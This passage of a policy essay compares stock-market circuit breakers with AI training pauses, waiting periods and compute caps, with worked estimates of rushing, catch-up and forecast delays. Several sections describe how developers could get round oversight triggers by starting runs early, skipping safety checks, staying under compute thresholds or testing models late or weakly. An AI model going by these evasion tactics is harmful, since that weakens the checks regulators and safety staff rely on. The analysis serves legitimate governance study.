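The MWCB Working Group concluded that the US thresholds of 7 and 13 percent do not create a magnet effect. Its main evidence was that the S&P 500 fell as much as 6.07 percent on 11 March without reaching 7 percent, and that the index kept falling after the halt on the four days when it did cross 7 percent. The lows on those four days were between 8 and 12.2 percent below the previous close. The group reasoned that the threshold had little to do with where prices settled.

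The second point does not answer the question, because a magnet effect speeds up the fall before a halt, and prices can keep falling afterwards whether or not the effect occurred. The low on 16 March is more useful, because the index came within a percentage point of the 13 percent threshold without crossing it. But this is a single case, and so is 11 March.

The approach to the threshold was also too short to study on three of the four days. The index crossed it one second after the market opened on 16 March, and in less than six minutes on 9 and 12 March. Investors had a long time to see a halt coming only on 18 March, when prices began to drop around 10:45 a.m. and the index crossed the threshold at 12:56 p.m. Index futures had hit their own limit overnight before the other three halts, so any rush may have happened before the stock market opened.

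Outside researchers disagree about whether the magnet effect occurred on these days. Kodres, in *Are Circuit Breakers Doing Their Job?*, thought that prices fell faster as they neared the threshold and judged the magnet effect to be "in play". But the World Federation of Exchanges, in *Circuit breakers and market quality*, found from detailed trading records that traders held back from aggressive trading just before the halts. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* deals mainly with what happened after the halts. It reports that the halts encouraged investors to buy the stocks that had fallen most, and concludes that they helped stabilise the market.

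Hui Chen, who worked on the magnet effect model, told MIT Sloan that the market showed "no obvious signs of market dysfunction" as it approached the threshold and probably would have been fine without the halts.

The evidence from March 2020 is therefore weak both for and against a magnet effect. A 15-minute halt does little harm to most investors, so any magnet effect at 7 percent was probably small. The effect could be much stronger at the 20 percent threshold, which closes the market for the day. The working group drew no conclusion about that threshold because the market has never come close enough to it under the present rules.

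### Fixed rules or discretion

If traders rush because they know where the threshold is, an obvious answer is not to tell them. In later papers, which Sifat and Mohamad summarise, Subrahmanyam argued for giving regulators some discretion over when to halt trading. He worried about both rushing and well-informed traders holding back orders to avoid setting off a halt, which leaves fewer people to trade with just when the market needs them. If the regulator adds some randomness to the decision, traders can't plan around it as easily.

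The inequality shows why this might work. The chance of a halt can rise from 1 percent to 50 percent in an afternoon under a published threshold, but it might stay near 5 percent all day if halts are discretionary. In that case, the fund in the first example would never have a reason to rush.

Discretion has drawbacks, though. Officials may hesitate, make mistakes or favour somebody. Traders will also study their decisions, so if officials always stop the market when it has fallen about 7 percent, they have a threshold even if they never publish it. Investors who don't know when they might be unable to sell may also be less willing to own shares.

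Chen suggested a middle course, in which regulators set thresholds wide enough to allow for the market's normal volatility and look for direct signs of disorderly trading instead of relying on price alone.

### A developer with a date to beat

A developer that expects a pause faces a similar choice. It should start a run early if

chance of a pause × cost of the delay > cost of starting before it is ready

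Suppose a developer plans a 90-day pretraining run and wants to start it on day 10, after ten more days of safety checks. Legislators are considering a six-week ban on new runs, which would begin on day 0 but let runs already under way continue. The developer can start just before the ban or wait.

| Choice | Run ends if the ban comes | Run ends if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Start on day 0 and skip the last checks | Day 90 | Day 90 |
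| Finish the checks first | Day 132 | Day 100 |

Suppose each day is worth $2 million to the developer. Even without a ban, starting on day 0 gains ten days, worth $20 million. But skipping the checks adds seven percentage points to the chance of having to scrap a $400 million run, an expected cost of $28 million. Without a ban, the developer would lose an expected $8 million by starting early, so it waits.

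The ban would add another 32 days of delay, costing the developer $64 million. Skipping safety checks to start early now pays if the chance of a ban is more than 8 ÷ 64, or 12.5 percent.

Traders who sell in a hurry bear most of the loss themselves, through a worse price, but much of the harm from a developer skipping checks may fall on other people. If skipping them also caused an expected $50 million of harm to outsiders, a developer that counted this harm would start early only if the chance of a ban were above 91 percent (58 ÷ 64 ≈ 0.91). One that ignored it would still start early at any chance above 12.5 percent. Haste could therefore be a more serious problem in AI than in markets, even if developers are no more inclined to rush than traders.

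The result depends heavily on the exemption for runs already under way. Without it, starting on day 0 would gain the developer nothing if the ban came and cost it $8 million if the ban didn't.

### Staying under a compute threshold

A threshold based on computing power, or compute, would have nearly the opposite effect. Developers know how much compute a run will use, so they can plan to stay just below the threshold.

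Suppose the same 90-day run uses 100,000 chips, each doing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second. The run would need about 3.1 × 10²⁶ calculations and would pass 10²⁶ on day 29. If passing 10²⁶ meant a six-week pause, the developer could end pretraining on day 28 and use the chips for something else, such as reinforcement learning.

Governments have used thresholds of this kind, though to impose duties rather than pauses. As Caputo explains, the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer then has to assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. President Biden's executive order on AI used 10²⁶, but President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office. The EU threshold counts cumulative training compute, and Caputo doubts that this wording covers longer reasoning unless regulators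 stretch it quite far.

If more compute always meant more danger, a developer that stayed below a compute threshold would be doing what the rule intended, not evading it. Staying below becomes a problem when the developer can get the same dangerous ability by a method the threshold doesn't count.

### Avoiding an assessed capability

A third kind of trigger depends on tests of what a model can do. A developer that wants to avoid a pause can test late, after it has got most of the benefit from the model. It can also test weakly, by giving the model poor tools or too little time.

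A developer could also avoid an assessment by improving the model in small steps. If a rule required a new assessment whenever a model became 10 percent more capable than the one before, five improvements of 9 percent each would make it 54 percent more capable without an assessment, because 1.09⁵ ≈ 1.54. Anthropic's waiting period allows the same thing.

This is close to Subrahmanyam's worry about informed traders. A trader who holds back an order to avoid a halt keeps information out of the price. A developer that holds back a test keeps information from its own safety staff as well as from regulators, so having a trigger can leave everyone less informed than having none.

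If one company crossing a threshold triggered a pause for all of them, a company that had fallen behind might instead welcome the pause or even try to cause it, much as the Chinese speculators pushed prices to the limit.

### Evidence from AI so far

The clearest examples of anticipation in AI concern chips. In October 2022 the US restricted exports to China of AI chips above certain limits, including one on how fast chips exchange data. Within about a month Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, a version of its A100 chip with connections slow enough to stay below that limit. In August 2023, when Chinese companies feared further restrictions, the Financial Times reported that Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had ordered $5 billion of Nvidia chips. The US tightened the rule that October. Companies everywhere were buying AI chips that year, so fear of the rules explains only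 part of the order. Still, both cases show that AI companies respond to thresholds and expected restrictions.

It is harder to tell whether developers have trimmed training runs to stay below a legal compute threshold, because many do not publish how much compute they use. A run below the threshold may also be small for unrelated reasons, such as a shortage of chips.

There is no comparable evidence from training pauses. No developer is publicly known to have started a run early, cut one short or delayed a test because it expected a pause. Developers had little opportunity to do so in 2026, because that year's pauses came with little or no warning and applied only to the company that called them.

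Teams inside a company might still have rushed. A team that expected management to stop its project had the same motive to rush as a company that expects a law, and OpenAI's staff had reason to expect another stop after the summer. People outside the company could not easily have seen such rushing.

Anthropic's 14-day wait, which staff can plan around, was only days old in early December. A law of the kind Amodei proposes would be a much stronger test of the magnet effect, because developers would probably have months to read the bill before it came into force and would have to comply with it.

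### Ways to reduce the rush

The simplest way to discourage a rush to start runs before a pause is to apply the pause to runs already under way. Developers can resume a saved run later, but a large team still has to stop midway and find other uses for thousands of chips. A milder version would exempt only runs that began before legislators announced the proposal, so that nobody could gain by starting one afterwards. But developers would then have a reason to start runs whenever they heard rumours of a proposal.

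Surprise can also prevent a rush before a pause, and the 2026 pauses were largely unexpected. But a law can't be secret, and a company that stops without warning gives assessors no time to prepare. People would also eventually learn what tends to cause a surprise pause. If every reported incident led to one, staff who wanted to keep their project running would have a reason not to report incidents.

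Graduated limits reduce the incentive to stay just below a threshold. Suppose a run has to wait 42 days if it uses more than 10²⁶ calculations. Increasing its compute from 1 percent below that threshold to 1 percent above it would then add 42 days to the wait. If the wait instead rose evenly from zero at 0.5 × 10²⁶ to 42 days at 1.5 × 10²⁶, the same increase would add less than a day. However, a graduated rule would affect more runs, and regulators would have to measure compute accurately over the whole range.

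Adding more thresholds is not enough. China had two, but the second was close to the first and had much more severe consequences, so investors had a stronger reason to rush once the market passed the first. Thresholds have to be close together, and the consequences have to increase only slightly from one to the next.

For capability triggers, regulators could add up all improvements since the last full assessment, so that developers couldn't avoid a trigger by dividing them into small steps. They could also let outside assessors choose when to test and what tools the model gets. Both would take more staff and access than assessors have now.

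A further safeguard is to require a pause unless the developer can show that a model is below the threshold. OpenAI's restriction of Astra came close to this. Under this rule, weak testing no longer helps a developer, because the pause stays in place when the evidence is poor. Some harmless models will also have to wait, and this will happen more often if newer models become harder to assess.

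## How much of a pause is made up afterwards

A developer that does not rush before a pause may still catch up after it. Net delay is how much later a given capability arrives because of a pause, after any catching up:

net delay = length of the pause − time made up

If a developer stops for 42 days and a capability arrives 30 days late, the developer has made up 12 days. The number of days made up depends on the capability. The next model might be a month late, while a capability several models away might be only a few days late.

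Developers can catch up if a pause leaves a compute overhang, meaning unused capacity in chips or methods. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* describes two extreme cases. In the first, progress resumes at its old rate, so a six-week pause delays everything by six weeks. In the second, progress follows an underlying curve, and developers jump back to it as soon as they are allowed to. AI Impacts expects the actual result to fall between the two but doesn't know where.

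The same uncertainty applies to how much a developer loses by pausing. In the first case, a leading developer that pauses alone loses six weeks of its lead. In the second, it keeps its lead, but the pause hardly delays anything.

### How developers catch up

Research on algorithms usually continues during a pause in training. Anthropic kept its smaller-scale research going during its delay, and what staff learn from small experiments can improve the next large run. The AI Futures Project has proposed a much stricter pause, in which companies would have to use all their computing power to serve customers. It expects that even then staff would find more efficient ways to run models, and that companies might produce training data ahead of time.

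Chips also keep arriving during a pause, because developers order them long in advance. Meanwhile, developers can use the chips they had set aside for pretraining on other work. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent these weeks on later stages of training anyway. METR's staff inside the company are better placed than outsiders to find out.

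Teams can prepare training runs during a pause and start them together when it ends. If a law stopped every developer, they might all start new runs in the same week after it lifted, and assessors would later have several new models to test at once.

A rough calculation shows how much these channels could recover. Suppose a developer postpones a 90-day pretraining run by six weeks, and its stock of chips doubles every year. By the new starting date it has 8 percent more chips. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimated that better algorithms make training compute go about 3.5 times as far each year, which is about 16 percent in six weeks. The developer can then get the same result in 72 days:

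90 ÷ (1.08 × 1.16) ≈ 72

The run ends on day 114 instead of day 90. The developer has made up 18 of the 42 days, and the net delay for this model is 24 days.

### When a restriction ends in a jump

According to AI Impacts, a limit on training compute leads to faster progress later only if progress can return most of the way to where it would have been, and either the limit ends suddenly or developers find a way around it.

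A limit could end suddenly if the government lets it expire, somebody meets its exit condition, legislators repeal it after a rival country makes a breakthrough, or a court finds it illegal. AI Impacts therefore advises planning for the end of a limit from the start, for instance by raising the ceiling gradually.

In the 2023 debate, the opponent of pausing who expected alignment research to stall also warned of a hardware overhang. Most proposals would have stopped training but not the development of better chips. The computing power a given sum buys had doubled about every two and a half years. At that rate, it would grow 16-fold during a ten-year pause and 256-fold during a twenty-year one. If governments lifted the pause all at once, developers could train far more capable models almost immediately, and people would have little time to find and correct faults. The opponent thought lifting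 the pause in stages would help only partly, and doubted that politicians would manage it carefully.

AI Impacts calls the general claim that slowing AI creates a dangerous overhang "far too strong". The claim doesn't apply to measures that make compute more expensive or slow the spread of ideas. Even a cap on training compute might not leave much of an overhang, because developers learn by doing. A developer would do better at a training run of 10²⁸ calculations if it had done one of 10²⁷ the year before. A developer that has been held back also has weaker AI tools for its research, less revenue and investment, and perhaps more trouble keeping talented staff.

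The length of the pause matters at least as much. At the rate the opponent assumed, six weeks of progress in chips adds about 3 percent to the computing power the same money buys. A pause of several years could end in a jump, but the pauses of 2026 were too short to leave much of an overhang. The forecasts suggest a different weakness, that these pauses have little effect on when the most dangerous capabilities arrive.

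### The forecasts of December 2026

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project used the group's forecasting model to estimate the effect of Anthropic's measures. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reported the results for two milestones:

- **Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR):** an AI as good at AI research as the best people, which could fully automate that research.
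- **Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI):** an AI that could automate nearly all white-collar work.

In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) ran the same group's model up to a later milestone, artificial superintelligence (ASI). *AI futures timelines and takeoff model Dec 2025 update* (2025) defines ASI as AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks.

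| Measure | Forecast by | Milestone | Net delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week pause in pretraining | Lifland | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days |
| 14-day waiting period | Lifland | SAR | About 2 weeks |
| 14-day waiting period | Lifland | TED-AI | About 4 weeks |
| 14-day waiting period | Gould and Bostock | ASI | 37 days |
| 60 to 90-day waiting period | Lifland | SAR | About 2 months |
| 60 to 90-day waiting period | Lifland | TED-AI | About 3.5 to 5 months |
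| 60-day waiting period | Gould and Bostock | ASI | 126 days |

Lifland's figures are medians, with a wide range of outcomes around them. For the pretraining pause, he assumes that research continues, and he thinks his figure is slightly too low. For the 14-day wait, he assumes that the developer keeps it up throughout takeoff, the period when AI increasingly speeds up its own development. For the 60 to 90-day wait, he assumes that it starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement in a model, which he calls generous. The real proposal covers only models with significantly greater capabilities, so it could achieve less.

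A net delay of 2 to 3 days is 5 to 7 percent of a 42-day pause, so the developer makes up the other 39 to 40 days.

The waiting period causes more delay for its length. In Gould and Bostock's results, a 14-day wait delays superintelligence by 37 days, or 2.6 times its length, and a 60-day wait delays it by 126 days, or 2.1 times its length. Both delays are still well below the sum of all the waits. Häggström counted 84 days of waiting for six generations of Claude, and 37 days is about 44 percent of that. Six 60-day waits would total 360 days, and 126 days is 35 percent of that. Gould and Bostock say the delays fall short because researchers keep working during each wait with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse.

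Allowing for catch-up, the 60-day waits in Amodei's proposal would add up to about four extra months. Without that allowance, waits of 60 to 90 days had seemed to total close to the extra year or two he hopes for. Gould and Bostock conclude that his proposals in their current form would not provide an extra year.

All the figures in the table come from one group's forecasting model, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation. The group has changed the model several times. An earlier version used the length of software tasks that AI can complete to predict when AI will take over all coding at the leading company. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), the forecasters admit that this method had "huge weaknesses", because nobody knows what task length corresponds to full automation, or whether any does. They now prefer to extrapolate from how much AI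 speeds up software engineers.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues have also changed their forecasts quickly. In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times would not have surprised it. It guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. In response, the group's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) forecast that SAR will probably arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows things down. In August, the group member who expected the fastest progress had put the chance of SAR before 2029 at 50 percent. If takeoff is slower than the group now expects, a waiting period will cause less delay, because researchers will lose less by using an older model.

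### Why a repeated wait adds up

Both kinds of pause can keep researchers from using a better model for a while. If they work more slowly without it, the time they lose is

time lost = days without the new model × (1 − old pace ÷ new pace)

Return to the developer whose next model comes 24 days late. Suppose that model would speed up research by 10 percent. Being without it for 24 days costs the developer about two days:

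24 × (1 − 1 ÷ 1.1) ≈ 2.2

The chips and algorithms available for later models are otherwise much the same as they would have been. A six-week pause can therefore make one model 24 days late but delay a distant capability by only about two days. The 10 percent is invented, and Lifland's calculation is more elaborate, but the small effect on later chips and algorithms is probably the main reason its result is small.

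The same formula applies to a waiting period, but the wait repeats with each new model. The models also matter more as AI takes over more of the research. Suppose the first new model speeds up research by 10 percent, and each later one gives a bigger boost, until the sixth doubles the pace. The table shows how much delay a 14-day wait would cause, assuming each model takes longer than 14 days to build.

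| New model | Pace of research compared with the model before | Days lost to the wait | Total days lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.1 times | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Second | 1.2 times | 2.3 | 3.6 |
| Third | 1.3 times | 3.2 | 6.8 |
| Fourth | 1.5 times | 4.7 | 11.5 |
| Fifth | 1.75 times | 6.0 | 17.5 |
| Sixth | 2 times | 7.0 | 24.5 |

More than half of the delay comes from the last two waits. This is also why the forecasts give a longer delay for TED-AI than for SAR, which comes earlier.

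The result depends on developers keeping the rule once it becomes burdensome. Anthropic calls its wait an experiment and could end it after the first model, in which case the delay in this example would be about a day. Lifland still sees some value in practising the technique now.

### Testing the forecasts against work on compute

The formula assumes that better AI models speed up research. Whitfill and colleagues start from the opposite assumption. In their theory, experiments limit progress in algorithms, and experiments need compute:

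rate of improvement ∝ (current level of algorithms)^(1−β) × (experiment compute)^λ

β measures how much harder new ideas become to find, and λ measures how much extra compute helps. Whitfill and colleagues combined this with data from 2019 to 2025, when research and training compute and the time horizon of AI agents both grew at steady rates. An agent's time horizon is the length of software task it can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long people need for the task. It follows that the time horizon's growth rate is proportional to that of compute, so if compute grows half as fast, the time horizon does too.

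As a check, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Time horizon rose with training compute roughly as the theory requires, although the gains levelled off somewhat at the highest compute levels. They did not consider evidence from two families decisive.

On this theory too, a short pause has little lasting effect if chips keep arriving, because compute grows so fast that recent experiments outweigh all the earlier ones. Anthropic did not stop its experiments, but suppose a developer stops all of its experiments for six weeks, and the compute term in the equation doubles every six months. Its algorithms are 42 days behind when it resumes. Six months later they are about 20 days behind, and after a year about 10.

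A lasting fall in the growth of compute has a much larger effect, which grows over time. Whitfill and colleagues used OpenAI's spending projections, in which growth slows towards the end of the decade. On those projections, AI that can do month-long tasks with 50 percent reliability arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80 percent reliability, the delay is seven years.

The two approaches disagree about waiting periods. If only compute limits research, taking the newest model away from researchers causes no delay. METR's estimate that AI already accounts for most of the speed-up at Anthropic is evidence against a view that strict. Whitfill and colleagues say their theory holds only until AI can keep accelerating software progress without a matching increase in compute. They also sketch a version that includes human researchers' work.

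Simulations with a modified version of the AI Futures Project's model test a far more severe cut, in which a company has to reduce all its research compute to a tenth and keep it there. In the median case, progress becomes about six times slower, with an 80 percent range of 3.5 to 8 times. It slows tenfold at first, then partly recovers because the search for better algorithms slows by less than that, and better algorithms get more out of the remaining training.

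If progress were ten times slower for six weeks, a company would lose about 38 days of progress (42 × 0.9), some of which it would recover later. That loss is more than ten times the net delay from pausing pretraining alone. The delay depends mostly on whether total research compute shrinks, rather than on whether one large run is postponed.

The modification also corrects a fault in the original model, which applies today's algorithms to all the training a company has ever done, as if a new method also improved old runs. The fault makes a halt in training seem to set a company back less than it does, and may partly explain why Lifland considers 2 to 3 days slightly too low.

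### Limits on research compute

The AI Futures Project therefore wants to limit research compute directly. In one version of its proposal, companies would have to use at least 70 percent of their computing power to serve customers and 25 percent for safety research, leaving at most 5 percent for making models more capable. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) sets out a simpler version, a 15 percent cap on capability research. In its example, a company without the cap spends 64 percent of its compute on this research, so the cap would cut that share by more than three quarters. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a cap starting in January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion, when AI rapidly improves AI, by a year.

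| Use of compute | Example company now | Same company close to a cap |
|---|---|---|
| Capability research | 64% | 19% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Checking for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

(The second column shows a setting a little looser than 15 percent, and the shares don't quite add up to 100 because of rounding.)

Enforcing a cap requires knowing what the chips are being used for. Larsen and Dean want each company to record every job on its chips, sort the jobs into capability research and everything else, and publish the totals, which an independent auditor would check. Work that helps both safety and capability would count as capability research, so that companies couldn't relabel it as safety research. The AI Futures Project would also discourage relabelling by making companies publish the code and results of their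 safety research, with limited exceptions. A company that labelled capability research as safety research would then be sharing it with its rivals.

Companies could also collect training data by serving customers. The AI Futures Project's best guess is that they should agree not to train on it, or on AI-generated data bought from others.

Capping AI R&D at a constant share of compute gains most of its extra time early in takeoff, when models are less capable, but the AI Futures Project thinks extra time is most valuable later. A limit on which models may do research would instead slow progress more at higher levels of capability. The group suggests allowing only models that finished training at least nine months earlier. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) found caps about as good as such a limit or slightly better, but would ideally combine the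 two.

### What a pause can achieve without much delay

For Anthropic's stated purposes, security and alignment, the next model's date matters more than the date of superintelligence. If the company finishes its security work before pretraining starts, thieves never get a chance to steal the new weights from a poorly defended system. That benefit remains even if Anthropic later makes up 40 of the 42 days, whereas a pause meant only to cause delay would be worthless with so little net delay.

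This also helps explain why Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" even though the delay shrinks to days under Lifland's forecast. Amodei was comparing the delay with the gaps between US companies, which he said are rarely more than a few months. Customers who want the best model may buy from a competitor while Anthropic's next one is late.

Other goals do require dangerous capabilities to arrive later. Lifland doesn't believe researchers are only a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence. Laws and international agreements also take years, and a pause that lets a company repair its environments gives legislators at most a few extra days before those capabilities arrive.

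Developers can also reduce risk without any delay. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) modelled a developer that divides its compute among capability research, safety research and customers. If the extra compute for safety comes entirely from customers, capabilities arrive on the same dates as before. In one case, the extra safety research cuts the chance that full-speed development ends in catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent, and in another from 25 to 14 percent. The best rule Gan tested that also took compute from capability research lowered the chance by less than one percentage point more.

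Gan's result depends on the assumption that more compute for safety research produces knowledge that makes AI less dangerous. If that research depends more on time for people to think, or on experiments that can't run in parallel, moving chips to it will achieve less. But the result shows that net delay is a poor measure of all of a safety policy's possible effects.

Several writers want to change the waiting period so that it produces better checks. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes that developers register a digital fingerprint of each saved copy of a new model with an auditor. For a set number of days, starting at 10 and perhaps rising to 90, staff could use that copy only for safety testing. The proposal would let training continue during this period, partly because delaying it would create an overhang in algorithms. It would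 also close the gap in Anthropic's rule for copies saved during training.

In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, Patel (2026) proposes that a model be publicly available for at least 90 days before it can help build its successor. Many more people would then examine each model than a developer could employ, although some would misuse it. The proposal also fits badly with holding back a dangerous model like Astra.

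### Pausing too early

Some people in the 2023 debate preferred a "surgical" pause because a pause can come too soon. One argument against six-month pauses in training is that society should move slowly through a critical window of capabilities, when efforts to reduce risk achieve the most. A pause before that window may use up political support and leave an overhang that lets developers move through the window faster.

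Suppose that without a pause, the window would open in 12 months and close in 24. Developers pause now for six months and later make up five of those months, two and a half before the window opens and two and a half while it is open.

| | Window opens | Window closes | Time in the window |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pause | Month 12 | Month 24 | 12 months |
| Six-month pause now | Month 15.5 | Month 25 | 9.5 months |

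The early pause delays the end by a net one month, but people have two and a half months less in the window. The pause adds time when there is less to study and removes it when there is more.

The same point about short pauses follows from the formula for lost time. Going without a new model for 24 days sets research back about two days if the model would speed up research by 10 percent, and twelve days if it would double the pace.

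Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, calls it a blunder to halt progress and then resume from a worse position, and prefers a speed that policymakers can adjust. Lifland, by contrast, would pause AI research as soon as possible to buy time and show China that the US is serious, then try to negotiate an international slowdown. He sees the pause as the start of a policy, so he is less worried that developers will catch up when the pause ends.

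Mindplex's *Bostrom on AI development*, a summary of a paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, reports that the best delay before launching superintelligence is usually modest, from months to a few years. The longest delays make sense when safety research moves at a moderate pace, because very fast research soon lowers the risk anyway, and waiting achieves little when research is very slow. His analysis weighs the risk of extinction against the lives that superintelligence might extend, so people who give more weight to future generations could reach a different answer.

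As with the surgical pause, it is hard to know when to pause. If SAR arrives in 2027, as the AI Futures Project now expects, a pause in late 2026 isn't very early. A developer that waits for clear signs of danger may also have too little time left to prepare a pause. A developer gives up little enough in a short pause that it can repeat them, so it doesn't have to choose one perfect moment, but it does have to be willing to pause again when it would give up more.

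### Why a burst of trading is different

Market activity also jumps after a trading halt, as Lee and colleagues found in New York. Traders had kept their orders ready, much as research teams can keep training runs ready.

The burst of activity after a pause has different effects in the two cases. A market halt has worked well if the price comes to reflect what people know and trading soon returns to normal. A training pause meant to delay dangerous capabilities has worked badly if developers soon catch up to where they would have been without it. Heavy trading also fades within days, whereas a developer that catches up has a more capable model, which it can use to build the next one even faster.

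Traders can't trade in a halted market, but a developer that pauses pretraining can continue research that improves its next run. Some of the catching up therefore happens during the pause, and slowing the restart can't undo it.

A staged restart would still prevent several large runs from starting at once. A developer could begin with the smallest run and let assessors examine the result before starting the next, as OpenAI planned for its largest reinforcement learning run. Tokyo's exchange similarly widens the permitted price range in steps at the opening.

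## Where activity goes when only some stop

A trading halt achieves little if everyone can trade the same stock on another exchange. The fourth premise of the case for training pauses is that little of the stopped activity moves elsewhere. Researchers can measure such shifts in markets because exchanges record every trade, but in AI most of them would happen inside companies, where outsiders see little.

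### Trading on other exchanges

One version of Subrahmanyam's model of the magnet effect has two markets for the same asset, a large one with a circuit breaker and a small "satellite" without one. As the price nears the threshold, some traders move their orders to the satellite to avoid being trapped by a halt. The large market becomes less volatile but also less liquid, while the satellite becomes busier and more volatile. Measuring only the large market would therefore make the circuit breaker look effective.

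US rules have often allowed a stock to trade elsewhere when one exchange stops trading it. Chakrabarty, Corwin and Panayides (2011), in *When a halt is not a halt*, studied mornings when the New York Stock Exchange delayed a stock's opening because its orders were out of balance, while people could still trade the stock elsewhere. A trader who goes elsewhere can get out at once but has to deal in a thin market, because most of the orders are waiting in New York. Those trades at least give other people a price to look at.

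When one exchange stops, trading can move to other venues with little loss of total volume. On 8 July 2015, a technical fault led the New York Stock Exchange to suspend all trading from 11:32 a.m. to 3:10 p.m. According to the SEC's *Corporate Stock Trading Volume, Spreads and Depth* (2016), total trading that day in company shares listed there was well within the normal range for the year. New York's share of the volume fell, while other venues, especially other exchanges, had unusually large increases.

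The other exchanges were free to continue because the fault affected only New York. But when a stock's main exchange declares a regulatory halt, for example because the company is about to publish important news, every other venue that trades the stock has to stop at the same moment, as PolicyRisk's *NYSE National Fine-Tunes Trading Pauses* (2025) explains. Regulators therefore prevent trading from moving elsewhere when the reason for the halt applies everywhere, and welcome it when one exchange's computers have failed.

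The same test is useful for AI. If a developer stops because its training environment leaks, its rivals have no reason to stop unless theirs leak too. Amodei wrote in September that similar but less severe incidents had happened across the industry, and that every frontier company should act as if the Hugging Face breach had happened to it.

### Halts that disturb other securities

Trading also moves between securities. Some traders bet on the price gap between two similar stocks. When one of the two stops trading, they may turn to other stocks, which then become busier and more volatile.

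Many separate halts can do more damage. On 24 August 2015, US shares opened sharply lower, and the rule for single securities halted trading more than a thousand times. Many of the halts were in exchange-traded funds, which hold a basket of stocks and themselves trade like a stock. Dealers normally keep a fund's price close to the value of its basket by buying whichever is cheaper and selling the other. They can't do this properly when some of the stocks have no current price.

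Suppose a fund holds ten stocks in equal amounts, and three of them are halted. If each of the three might reopen up to 10 percent higher or lower, the value of its holdings is uncertain by up to 3 percent either way. A dealer who usually earns a few hundredths of a percent on a trade will demand a much larger margin or stop trading. On 24 August the prices of some funds fell far below the value of their holdings, which set off halts in the funds too.

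A market-wide circuit breaker avoids this problem by stopping trading in the funds and their holdings at the same time. For a similar reason, the Brady panel wanted trading in stocks, futures and options to stop together.

### Rival developers

A sell order that can't trade in New York can go to another exchange almost immediately, but a training run doesn't move to another company that way. When Anthropic postpones pretraining, OpenAI and Google continue with the runs they had already planned and don't each add one to replace it. Customers, money, chips and staff may move to them, but this takes months.

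A pause can still lower or raise the total risk, depending on how much work moves and who does it:

risk that remains = share of the paused work that moves × (rival's risk per unit of work ÷ pausing developer's risk per unit of work)

The share of paused work that moves to a rival, multiplied by how many times as dangerous the rival's methods are, gives the fraction of the intended risk reduction that is lost. If a quarter of the work moves to a rival whose methods are twice as dangerous, the result is 0.5, and the pause removes half the risk it was meant to remove. A result of 1 means the pause achieves nothing. If the same quarter moves to a rival whose methods are more than four times as dangerous, the pause increases the risk.

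Chips could move from a developer that pauses to one that doesn't. Anthropic rents computing capacity from SpaceX, which has a competing AI business. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that their two agreements will be worth about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery, and that either side can end them with 90 days' notice. If Anthropic stopped for a year and gave the chips back, SpaceX could train its own models on them. A six-week delay is unlikely to move any chips this way because it is shorter than the notice period.

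The more immediate loss is the developer's position relative to its competitors. Amodei sees a gap of a few months between US companies. If that means three months, a six-week delay is almost half the gap. In the earlier example, the developer made up 18 of the 42 days, so its next model would be 24 days late, or about a quarter of the gap.

Rivals did not publicly use the 2026 pauses to call for more speed, but they did not pause just because another lab had. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, reported that Anthropic saw no need to pause alongside OpenAI in August. Anthropic paused some training soon afterwards, but only after it found incidents of its own.

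On 12 September, the day of Amodei's first pacing essay, Elon Musk wrote that "Dario is right". *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About* (Mok, 2026) reports that Altman agreed that developers need to pace the frontier, and that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction correct. All three endorsed a slower pace for the industry without committing a company to stop. OpenAI stopped eight days later because of its own incident.

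### Other countries

In the passage that StanislavKrym quotes, Amodei says the US lead over Chinese models is rarely more than six to twelve months. He also argues that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead. On those figures, a six-week delay by every US developer would use between 12 and 23 percent of the lead. Gould and Bostock forecast that a 60-day waiting period would delay superintelligence by 126 days, which would use between 35 and 69 percent of the lead.

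In an older interview with ChinaTalk, Amodei imagined a two-year lead over China and suggested spending six months, a quarter of it, on making AI safe. A quarter of a six-month lead is about six and a half weeks. Anthropic's present delay still fits that ratio, but the longer waits he now proposes would not.

These sums assume that Chinese developers continue at the same speed when American ones slow down. But Chinese developers may slow down too, because some of their progress comes from distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one. If US companies release better models later, Chinese companies have less to learn from. *America First*, a newsletter post, argues that coordinated pacing in the US would therefore probably slow open models elsewhere, so US companies might keep their lead, though it describes this as speculation. The argument is weaker if US companies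 keep releasing models on schedule and delay only what they train next.

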